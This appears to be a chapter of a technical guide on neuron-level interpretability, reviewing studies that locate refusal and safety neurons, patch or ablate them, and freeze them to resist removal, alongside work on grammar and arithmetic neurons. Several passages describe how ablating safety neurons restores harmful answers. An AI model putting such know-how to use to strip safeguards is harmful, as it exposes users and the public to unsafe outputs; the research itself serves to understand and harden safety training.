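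Refusal has no such natural output. The logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" may not reliably separate refusals from helpful answers, because many of both begin with "I". Using the log-probability of a complete refusal, such as "I can't help with that", would favour neurons that produce these particular words, including some that have no part in the decision to refuse. Contrasting activations at the last token of the prompt may introduce the same bias, but the gradient score is defined in terms of the chosen wording.

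Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on distress in Gemma 3 27B shows how much preparation it can take to trace an open-ended behaviour. The model shows distress when a user gives it impossible arithmetic puzzles over several turns and keeps rejecting its answers. They condensed the conversation into one short prompt and added a steering vector to bring out the distress. They then collected neurons that the vector influenced, and had another language model keep only those that seemed related to apology or distress. The resulting neurons are bound to look relevant because they were selected partly for looking relevant.

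## Comparing a model before and after training

If a model refuses harmful requests only after safety training, researchers can give the versions from before and after training the same text and look for neurons whose activations differ. They don't need two well-matched groups of prompts, as they would when contrasting prompts, or an output to differentiate, as they would when using gradients. Because the text is the same, its subject and wording can't explain the difference. But safety training may also change the model's tone or the length of its answers, so a neuron whose activations differ may have nothing to do with safety.

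### The change score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, using versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained each base model on ordinary conversations with an assistant, then trained it for safety with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer, here the less harmful one, more probable relative to the rejected one.

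Let M₁ be the model before safety training and M₂ the model after it. M₁ answers a set of prompts, and M₂ then reads M₁'s answers instead of writing its own, so that both models have activations for the same tokens. The change score of neuron j is

S_j = √( (1/N) Σ_w Σ_t [h_j(M₁; w, t) − h_j(M₂; w, t)]² )

where w runs over the prompts, t over the positions from which a model predicts the tokens of the answer, and N is the total number of these positions. Chen and colleagues used 200 prompts and answers of up to 256 tokens, which gave about 40,000 positions.

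Because the score squares each difference, opposite changes can't cancel. A neuron that is 0.1 higher in M₂ at half of the positions and 0.1 lower at the other half has a mean difference of zero but a change score of 0.1. Like a raw contrast score, the change score favours neurons with large activations. Chen and colleagues also tried reading activations at the prompt tokens, but neurons found from the answers gave more stable results.

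*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025), a revised version of the paper, calls the method inference-time activation contrasting and again identifies about 5% of neurons as safety neurons. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

### Why each neuron had to keep its meaning

Comparing a neuron's activations in two models only makes sense if the neuron has the same function in both. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. If it reversed the signs of both u_j, one of the neuron's input vectors, and d_j, its output vector, the neuron would contribute exactly what it did before, but its activation would have the opposite sign and its change score would be large. If training turned d_j in a new direction, the same activation would add a different vector to the residual stream, and copying activations from one model to the other would make little sense.

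Chen and colleagues avoided this by training with (IA)³, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns one factor ℓ_j for each neuron:

h_j′ = ℓ_j h_j

For Llama 2, this means training 352,256 numbers, about 0.005% of the model's parameters. Training changes only the strength of each neuron's contribution. Each neuron still responds to the same directions in the residual stream and adds a multiple of the same vector.

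Because training could only rescale MLP neurons, copying the activations of all of them from M₂ into M₁ would have to reproduce the effect of safety training. The experiment can therefore show how few of these neurons are enough, but not that safety training normally works through MLP neurons rather than attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their findings would change with full fine-tuning.

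### Dynamic activation patching

Patching usually tests the effect on a single next token, but the safety of an answer depends on many tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the patch for every token that the model writes:

1. M₂ reads the prompt, and the researchers store the activations of the selected neurons.
2. M₁ reads the same prompt with these activations in place of its own. Everything else in M₁ runs as usual.
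3. The patched M₁ predicts the next token, which the researchers add to the text.
4. Both models read the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The patched M₁ chooses every token of the answer, but M₂ supplies new activations as the text grows. If the request is harmful and M₁ begins its answer with "Sure", M₂ then processes the request followed by "Sure", even though it might have begun with "I'm sorry" itself. The activations it supplies for this text may still turn the answer into a refusal.

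The copied activations also carry the effects of changes elsewhere in M₂. A selected neuron in layer 25 may have a different activation because training rescaled other neurons in earlier layers, including some outside the set. A successful patch therefore shows that the set transmits enough of the effect of training to change the answers, but not that training acted mainly on those neurons.

### What 20,000 neurons restore

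Chen and colleagues measured safety with a cost model, a separate network trained to give each answer a score, where lower means safer. They patched more and more neurons in order of change score and settled on 20,000. These are the average scores on 200 questions from BeaverTails, a test set of harmful questions that they had not used to find the neurons:

| | Share of neurons patched | Before safety training | Before, with patching | After safety training | Share of gain restored |
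|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

The last column is the improvement from patching divided by the improvement from safety training. Chen and colleagues report that patching recovers over 90% of the trained model's safety performance. That is true if we divide the patched score by the trained one, but the unpatched Gemma already reaches 60% by this measure. Patching recovers over 90% of the improvement from safety training in two of the three models.

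The effect carried over to other kinds of harmful prompt. On three further test sets, including one of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), patching restored between 67% and 104% of the gain. It also made the base models safer, although they had not been trained on conversations. Patching barely reduced general language ability. In the models trained on conversations, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.1 on Wikipedia text.

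As a control, Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the selected set. This had no visible effect on safety, and the difference from the selected neurons was highly significant in every model. But the control didn't match the size of the intervention. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, and in all three models the selected neurons had scores above roughly 0.035. Most random neurons had therefore changed less than that, and replacing an activation with a nearly identical one can't do much. The control shows that patching just any 20,000 neurons wouldn't have the same effect, but a harder test would be to patch neurons whose activations change just as much for a reason unrelated to safety.

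Other results suggest that the findings hold across training runs and sets of prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%. Neurons selected using other sets of safety prompts had similar effects. A classifier trained on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the last prompt token also predicted whether the model's answer would be harmful, with 79.4% accuracy on new test sets.

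The neurons' function is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that the output vectors of the top neurons promote conjunctions, closing brackets and words related to food, but no tokens related to safety. In Llama 2 and Mistral, the neurons are spread over many layers but are most common in late ones, while in Gemma they are mainly in the first and last layers.

### The trade-off between safety and helpfulness

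Safety training often makes a model less helpful, an effect called the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues looked for its cause by training models on seven sets of preferences: two each for safety, helpfulness and reasoning, and one for extracting information from text. They ranked neurons by change score for each set and compared the rankings. In Llama 2, the safety and helpfulness rankings were strongly correlated with each other and much less similar to the rankings for the other abilities.

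About 15,000 neurons were selected for both safety and helpfulness. If both lists contained 20,000 neurons, two random lists in Llama 2 would share only about 1,100. Chen and colleagues then copied the activations of the shared neurons between the model trained for safety and the one trained for helpfulness:

| | Activations from the helpful model, in the safe model | Activations from the safe model, in the helpful model |
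|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Cost +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | Cost −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
| Mistral | Cost +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | Cost −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
| Gemma | Cost +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | Cost −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

The safe models became more helpful and less safe, and the helpful models became safer and less helpful. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off arises because safety and helpfulness need different activations in the same neurons.

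The experiment supports the idea that the shared neurons carry both properties. It also partly resolves the doubt about the random control, because safety moves in opposite directions when the neurons stay the same and only the source of the activations changes. The experiment is weaker evidence about what causes the trade-off. Each model was trained for only one goal, so one would expect a patch that makes the first model resemble the second to bring over the second's weaknesses too. A model trained for both goals might learn activations that serve both. Testing whether the trade-off depends on the overlap would also require patching the neurons that the two lists don't share.

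### Base and instruct models

Herring and colleagues ran their search separately on the base and instruct versions of each model, then compared the two resulting sets of neurons. The search ranks neurons by the difference in their activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They did not measure how much each neuron had changed during training.

The top refusal neurons are in similar layers in the base and instruct models. In Llama-3.2-1B, 82% of the top 200 were in the last three layers in the base model and 87% in the instruct model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share fell from 72.5% in the base model to 58% in the instruct model. Herring and colleagues describe the late position as identical in base models, which overstates the match for Qwen.

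The neurons' effects differ more between base and instruct models. Ablation greatly reduced refusals in the instruct models, but Herring and colleagues found no meaningful change in the base models. They conclude that base models can already tell harmful from harmless requests, and that training makes this ability control whether the model refuses. However, five of the eight base models refused only 2% to 12.1% of the requests before ablation, too few for it to show much. In the Llama-3.1-70B base model, refusals fell from 12.1% to 3.0%, a larger proportional fall than in half of the instruct models. In the Qwen2.5-72B base model, they fell from 35.4% to 21.2%. These changes rest on 9 and 14 answers, so they may be partly chance, but they don't fit the claim that only instruct models respond.

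Amplification avoids this problem because a model that rarely refuses can still refuse more. When Herring and colleagues doubled the neurons' activations and asked how to pick a lock, the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B refused in stronger terms, while the base version wrote about the best way to pick a padlock. They report that no multiplier made the base models refuse. This is better evidence that the neurons have a different role after training, although their examples come from one prompt and two small models.

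### How many neurons survive training

Herring and colleagues also counted how many of the top 200 neurons the base and instruct versions had in common:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 17 | 28 |
| Capitals | 29 | 58 |
| Verb agreement | 39 | 24 |

They conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons while preserving the layers they are in. An overlap of 17 out of 200 does look small, but it is far above chance. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 in total. Two random sets of 200 would share on average

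200 × 200 / 131,072 ≈ 0.3

neurons. Since both sets are concentrated in the last three layers, it is fairer to calculate the chance overlap there. These layers have 24,576 neurons, of which the base set contains 164 and the instruct set 174, so we would expect

164 × 174 / 24,576 ≈ 1.2

shared neurons. Even if both sets lay entirely within one layer, chance would give only about five. The two searches therefore agree much more than unrelated ones would, and some of the neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts were clearly there before instruction training.

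The other 183 neurons were not necessarily replaced. A neuron that ranks 190th in the base model and 210th in the instruct model counts as lost, although it has hardly changed. The selection is also noisy, since Herring and colleagues used only eight prompts per group for these sets. Interpreting the overlap requires repeating the search within one model, using new prompts, and counting how many neurons come up again. An overlap of 17 would suggest modest changes if two searches in the same model shared only 40 neurons, but a thorough replacement if they shared 190. Herring and colleagues do not report this number.

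The other two tasks are a further reason for caution. A base model can already complete "The parents" with "are", so there is no obvious need for instruction training to build new neurons for it. Yet the overlap for verb agreement in Qwen2.5-3B is 24, lower than the 28 for refusal. A small overlap is therefore not by itself a sign that training has built a new mechanism. "Partly preserved, with an unknown amount of turnover" is a safer reading than "largely replaced".

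### Verb agreement across pretraining

Comparing only two versions of a model doesn't show what happened in between. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows verb agreement through pretraining in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies (checkpoints) from many stages of training. The paper covers one model with 1 billion parameters and ten training runs of a model with 410 million. Its prompts are pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

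At each checkpoint, they scored the MLP neurons at the subject ("key") with RelP, the method that estimates a neuron's effect from a simplified gradient. They used 400 pairs for the scores and tested the top-ranked neurons on 192 others. Let G be the average of log p(is) − log p(are) after the singular opening, and G′ the same quantity after the plural one, where it should be negative. They defined

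necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_patched) / (G − G′)

G_ablated is the value after setting the neurons' activations to their average, and G_patched is the value after giving the neurons their activations from the plural opening. Necessity is 1 if ablation removes the preference for "is", and sufficiency is 1 if patching reverses the preference as fully as changing the subject would. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons for which necessity and sufficiency both reach 0.5. To save computation, they tested only powers of two and estimated the number by interpolation.

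The models learned agreement early. At step 512 of 143,000, they still always chose the singular verb. By step 2,000, the larger model chose the right verb for both members of 99.0% of the pairs, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%.

The neurons behind this stable behaviour kept changing. In most runs, the number needed to reach 50% fell after the models had learned agreement and levelled off about halfway through training. The fall wasn't steady. In the larger model, the set shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 41 at step 50,000. But all 21 neurons from step 18,000 had been in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were in the final set. In two of the smaller runs, the number rose sharply late in training, when the training loss spiked.

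The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the position of the verb changed more. In the larger model, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. To find out which head a neuron's effect passed through, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activation twice, once normally and once while holding constant what a given head took from the neuron's position. Any part of the effect that disappeared the second time had passed through that head. Early on, most of the top neurons worked through one of the heads in layer 15, and by the end most worked through the head in layer 13.

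This could happen even if the neurons at the subject still respond to the same things. Their output stays in the residual stream, where later heads can read it. If a head in layer 13 learns to read the number signal, the same neurons become part of a new route.

Yao and colleagues also assembled a very small circuit for the larger model's final checkpoint, with 18 neurons and the head in layer 13. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. To choose them, the researchers collected 21 candidates, some by hand, and removed three that made little difference. This procedure was separate from the one that produced the shrinking sets described above, which only include neurons at the subject.

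For this circuit, G was 3.48 on the test pairs and fell to 0.76 after ablation, so its necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78%. Its sufficiency is 83%. The head alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, so the 18 neurons add only 11 and 15 percentage points. The circuit also works on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%, but it fails when an adverb follows the opening. Yao and colleagues don't regard it as the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

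### Retraining with the safety neurons frozen

The agreement neurons stayed much the same even though training was free to change them. In *SafeNeuron*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead prevented training from changing certain neurons, to make refusal harder to remove from open models. They first selected neurons with higher activation on harmful than on harmless prompts, as measured by either Cohen's d or the difference of means relative to other neurons in the same layer. This selection misses gated neurons that respond to harm with a large negative activation. They then froze the selected neurons' weights and trained the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe answers.

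They tested each model on 313 harmful prompts, both intact and with its safety neurons removed. The table gives the number of harmful answers before and after removal:

| | Original model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with safety neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 279 | 0 → 245 | 0 → 183 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 → 270 | 0 → 255 | 0 → 56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 176 | 2 → 22 | 1 → 20 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 → 62 | 0 → 23 | 0 → 23 |

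Ordinary DPO nearly eliminated harmful answers from the intact models, but removing the neurons brought most of them back in the two Qwen models. Freezing helped greatly in Qwen2.5-14B and moderately in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other two models, ordinary DPO protected nearly as well as freezing. The main results don't include a comparison with removing random neurons, so some of the increase in harmful answers may come from general disruption.

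Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure in Qwen2.5-7B, each time also freezing the newly found safety neurons. Over three rounds, the number of safety neurons rose from 3,717 to 5,218, and harmful answers after removal fell from 279 to 158, which is still half of the prompts. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 73.6% to 69.0%, although Wang and colleagues describe general abilities as stable. Ordinary DPO had raised accuracy on the same problems to 78.0%.

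The opposite strategy, SN-Tune, strengthens the safety neurons themselves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, the number of harmful answers after removal fell only from 279 to 273.

A neuron's activation can change even when its weights are frozen, because earlier layers can still change its input. So the retrained models may have used the frozen neurons in new ways as well as using other neurons. The better results after removal suggest that at least some of the refusal behaviour moved to other neurons, most clearly in Qwen2.5-14B.

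### Does training create, move or reconnect neurons?

Training could produce a new behaviour by changing a neuron's input weights so that it responds to inputs it didn't respond to before. It could also move a function from some neurons to others, or leave a neuron's responses unchanged but change which later parts of the model use its output. Telling these cases apart requires knowing, for both versions of the model, what a neuron responds to and how its activation affects later computation.

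Chen and colleagues showed that a model can become much safer without new neurons. They trained Llama 2 with (IA)³, which could only strengthen or weaken the existing neurons, and its score on BeaverTails fell from −2.4 to −11.8 (lower is safer). Meta's own chat version scored a similar −14.0, but Meta's training could change every weight and may have lowered the score in a different way.

For refusal in ordinary instruct models, reconnection is plausible but unproven. Herring and colleagues' findings would fit this explanation if the neurons they found in the base model kept responding to harm and later layers learned to turn this signal into a refusal. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found that the refusal neurons they identified in Qwen3 instruct models already largely separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models,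 which supports the first half of this account. However, the small overlap between Herring and colleagues' sets of neurons could equally mean that the function moved to other neurons. Yao and colleagues traced the clearest case of reconnection, in which many of the same neurons stayed important while the head that carried their signal changed. But they studied grammar during pretraining, and refusal training may work differently.

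Patching between base and instruct models could help decide the matter. A researcher would first check that training had barely changed the output vectors of the instruct model's refusal neurons, then replace the neurons' activations with those from the base model on the same harmful requests. If the instruct model still refused after the replacement, but stopped refusing when the neurons were ablated, the base model's activations would be good enough, and training must have changed how later layers use them. If the replacement stopped it from refusing, training must have changed the activations, either through those neurons or through the layers before them.

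## Removing neurons and keeping only the chosen ones

Contrasts, probes, gradients and comparisons between models produce a list of candidate neurons. Researchers can then remove the listed neurons to test whether they are necessary (a removal test), and remove the other neurons to test whether the listed ones are sufficient (a retention test). For verb agreement, completeness is the score for the removal test and faithfulness is the score for the retention test.

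### Two neurons that can replace each other

Suppose that two neurons, P and Q, favour words beginning with a vowel after "an", and that a later part of the model combines their outputs. We measure the preference as a logit difference, which is 4 in the intact model. The result of a removal depends on how the later part combines them:

| Neurons left active | Either is enough | Both are needed | Effects add up |
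|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only P | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Only Q | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either P or Q is enough to produce the preference, removing just one of them changes nothing, but removing both destroys the preference. Someone who removed neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Gradients can be misleading in the same way, because the slope for each neuron is zero while the other is already producing the full preference. The set containing only P therefore fails the removal test but passes the retention test.

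If the model needs both neurons, the results are reversed. Removing P destroys the preference, so P is necessary, but keeping P without Q doesn't preserve any of it, so P is not sufficient. If the neurons' effects add up, removing P removes only part of the preference and keeping P without Q preserves only part of it. Whether P counts as necessary or sufficient then depends on the threshold the researcher sets.

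The pair passes both tests in all three cases, and would still pass with a thousand idle neurons added to it.

### How the neuron community study works

Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied both tests on a large scale. They didn't start from a behaviour. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are repeatedly influential together, and only afterwards asked what each group does. The search has four steps:

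1. **Attribution.** They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million prompts chosen for particular behaviours. At the last token of each prompt, they computed the activation-times-gradient score described earlier. They kept the five neurons with the largest absolute scores in each of the first 30 layers.
2. **Graph.** They connected two neurons if both appeared in these top fives on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict.
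3. **Community detection.** An algorithm called Leiden divided the graph into groups of strongly connected neurons, the communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. **Causal tests.** They tested the communities on another ten million prompts.

The second step has to correct for how often each neuron is influential, because two neurons that are often influential will often be influential on the same prompts by chance. Suppose each of two neurons is in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, both would be in the top five on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. Shilov and colleagues required a count at least eight standard deviations above the expected one, which would be about 1,250 prompts here. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than 20%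 of prompts.

The tests compare the model's next-token probabilities p with the probabilities q after an intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary. For a community and a set S of the layers it spans, there are three interventions, all of which set activations to zero at the last token only:

| Test | What the researchers remove in the layers S | Required divergence |
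|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community's neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model initially gives the next token a probability of 1, the divergence is −log q, using the natural logarithm, where q is the token's probability after the change. The divergence reaches the 0.7 threshold when q falls to about 0.50, and stays below the 0.2 threshold as long as q is above 0.82.

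The third test checks whether removing the MLPs in S significantly changes the prediction. On some prompts, these MLPs hardly affect it, so the prediction would stay about the same whichever neurons were kept, even if none were. A low divergence in the sufficiency test is therefore informative only if removing the MLPs harms the prediction.

### Six neurons after "an"

One community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". That percentage doesn't measure how often the community works after "an", so Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without first checking whether the community passed on them. They focused on six members of the community, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These layers also contain four always-on neurons.

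| MLP neurons left in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| All except the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Only the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

In the intact model, the top token had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and ten of them preserve most predictions.

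One example suggests that the six neurons help the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, it is "crucial", which is also an adjective meaning "important" but starts with a consonant. On some prompts the removal had little effect, mainly in common expressions such as "to give you an example", presumably because the model had seen the whole phrase before.

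Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing them together with almost all the other neurons in the same layers, so the effects of removals don't simply add up. Some of the other neurons may favour words like "crucial", and their influence may dominate when only the six are missing.

The sufficiency result applies to all ten neurons together. The four always-on neurons are not enough by themselves, but the test doesn't show how well the other six would do without them.

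### Which of the six the model can spare

Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 ways of keeping some of the six neurons, on 100 prompts where the community had already passed the tests. They kept the four always-on neurons throughout and removed the remaining MLP neurons in the six layers. Since each of the six is in a different layer, we can identify them by layer:

| Members kept | Average divergence |
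|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the prediction, yet removing it from the full set changes almost nothing. This is close to the case where either P or Q is enough. Shilov and colleagues call it redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

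Some communities are organised differently. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### A check against known addition neurons

A search through millions of prompts could produce groups that pass the tests without matching any real mechanism, so it helps to compare them with neurons whose function is known. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons that carry out addition in layer 18 of the same model. Comparing against these neurons isn't a fully independent check, because three people worked on both papers, but the methods are quite different.

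Feucht and colleagues first searched for a small subspace of the residual stream, a few directions that hold the sum. They trained it so that patching only this part from one prompt into another makes the model give the other prompt's answer. They then selected the neurons whose output vectors lie largely within it, using the score

ω_j = ‖Rᵀ d_j‖ / ‖d_j‖

where the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. A neuron that writes only into the subspace has a score of 1, and one that writes only outside it has a score of 0. For addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4.

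Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Keeping the 28 and setting the layer's other MLP neurons to zero left accuracy at 86%, so the set is nearly sufficient within its layer. Most of the new errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that help with large sums.

Removal also helped to identify what individual neurons contribute. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, the model moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. They make the answer more precise, but the model can get close without them. The model also uses the same 28 neurons for questions such as which month is six months after August, where it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February.

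Besides the neurons for addition and weekdays, the attribution score used by Shilov and colleagues recovered 20 of the 26 neurons for questions about hours and 13 of the 16 for months, which supports the first step of the search. The later steps also produced a community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that is necessary and sufficient on a range of addition prompts. Removing this community changed the model's prediction after "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four".

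### How much of the model's behaviour the communities cover

On 10.3% of the test prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7% when a single community had to pass in at least four layers at once, and 3.3% for at least twelve. When communities were limited to 16 neurons each, at least one passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

Shilov and colleagues call such prompts "explained", but the explanation is partial because attention and the other layers still run and may produce most of the behaviour.

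Some communities will also pass by luck, because there are thousands of them and each can pass in different combinations of its layers. To estimate this effect, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers the same, and repeated the tests. When they used one million prompts to find the communities, the shuffled ones covered 2.91% of prompts and the real ones covered 9.94%. We should therefore compare a coverage of 10% with about 3%, not with zero. The shuffled communities may do so well partly because a single decisive neuron, like the one for copying names, can make a group of otherwise unrelated neurons pass.

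The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons in the first step:

| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Without gradients, the communities did no better than shuffled ones, which suggests that high activity alone is a poor guide to which neurons work together. This result doesn't rule out contrast scores, which subtract a neuron's activation on a second group of prompts.

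A language model sorted the communities by function. By its labels, 42.3% complete common phrases such as "each other", and 19.5% suppress or promote a particular word. Grammar accounts for only 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the covered prompts. These behaviours all show in the next token. The study doesn't cover refusal or other properties of a whole answer.

The search may have missed small groups of neurons behind the uncovered 90% of prompts, so those prompts don't show that most behaviour depends on many neurons. The search ignores everything before the last token and leaves out the last two layers, where influence is less concentrated. At each setting, Leiden assigns a neuron to only one community, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Results also depend on which texts go into the graph. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models reserve small groups of neurons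 for frequent computations that need exact answers, but frequent behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find.

### What replaces the removed activation

"Removing" a neuron always means giving it some other activation, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Take an invented neuron that favours vowels after "an". Its activation averages 5 on prompts ending in "an" and 0.2 on text in general. On one such prompt it is 5.5:

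| Replacement | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.5 |
| Average over general text | 0.2 | −5.3 |
| Average over prompts ending in "an" | 5 | −0.5 |

The last replacement leaves nearly all of the neuron's influence in place, so the neuron would seem unnecessary. In a retention test, the same replacement would make almost any set of neurons seem sufficient, because the neurons meant to be removed would still push the model towards vowels. Replacing an activation with its average removes only what varies within the dataset and, like patching, keeps whatever the prompts have in common.

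The replacement may also be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron's activation is always close to −3, setting it to zero moves it as far from its usual value as setting it to −6. The average can have the same problem, since a neuron that is always near 5 or −5 may average zero. The later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, and the output may change only for that reason.

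Resampling avoids impossible values by using the neuron's activation from another, randomly chosen prompt, but the result depends on which prompt is chosen. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the outputs of whole layers with outputs from 15 other prompts. On average this removed the layer's contribution to the model's top prediction, but the effect varied widely between replacements. Resampling can also create unnatural combinations. For example, a layer might carry information from a sentence about baseball while the layers around it process one about France.

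Such damage makes a set of neurons look more necessary than it is in a removal test, and less sufficient than it is in a retention test. The damage can be much greater in a retention test, because the researcher changes nearly every neuron in the layer. The retention result for "an" is therefore impressive, since the predictions survived the zeroing of 86,006 neurons. If they hadn't, we couldn't have told whether the six neurons were insufficient or the zeros had disrupted the model.

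The simplest precaution is to repeat a test with another replacement, as Arora and colleagues did for verb agreement with both averages and zeros.

### What to compare a removal with

The usual control, removing a random set of the same number of neurons, is a weak test because most neurons have little effect at any one token. The six "an" neurons had a far greater effect than six random ones, but many other sets of six influential neurons would have too.

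Matching the number of neurons in each layer makes the control stricter, because a change in an early layer passes through many later ones, while a change in the last layer acts on the logits directly. The shuffled communities are an even stricter control, because they match the layers and also contain only neurons from successful communities, so every neuron in them matters on at least some prompts.

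A single random set isn't enough, since it may contain an influential neuron by chance. With K random sets, of which k have at least as large an effect as the selected set, a standard estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

(k + 1) / (K + 1)

With one random set, this can't fall below 50%. It takes 19 sets to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%.

A retention test needs its own control, which keeps random neurons instead of removing them. For the six "an" neurons, the layer necessity test is close to such a control, because it keeps only the four always-on neurons, and adding six random ones out of 86,016 would probably change little.

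### When later layers compensate

Removing part of a model can also have too small an effect, because later parts compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements, such as ones about which sport a player is known for.

They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction when it is multiplied by the final matrix, ignoring everything in between. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace the layer's output. If a layer directly adds 3 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 1, later layers must have made up the other 2.

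McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also takes its output away from later layers. In one example, after they removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention output of layer 20 contributed more. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less when earlier layers had raised it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

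Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report a related pattern in unmodified models. In five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3, a layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's output in the input to the next layer, the cancellation grew stronger. When they removed that output, the next layer in many cases instead added some of what was missing. They caution that such extreme changes create states that never occur in normal use, and that the response to removal may come from a separate repair mechanism.

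The cancellation is selective. Suppose a change Δ in the earlier layer's output makes the next layer respond with approximately λΔ. The residual stream then changes by

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ) Δ

Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer completely cancels many of the directions in which the earlier layer's output was strongest (λ near −1) and reinforces others (λ near 0.5). If a neuron's output vector lies in one of the cancelled directions, the neuron can affect the prediction only through what the next layer does with its output, so the direct effect calculated from that vector would exaggerate the neuron's importance.

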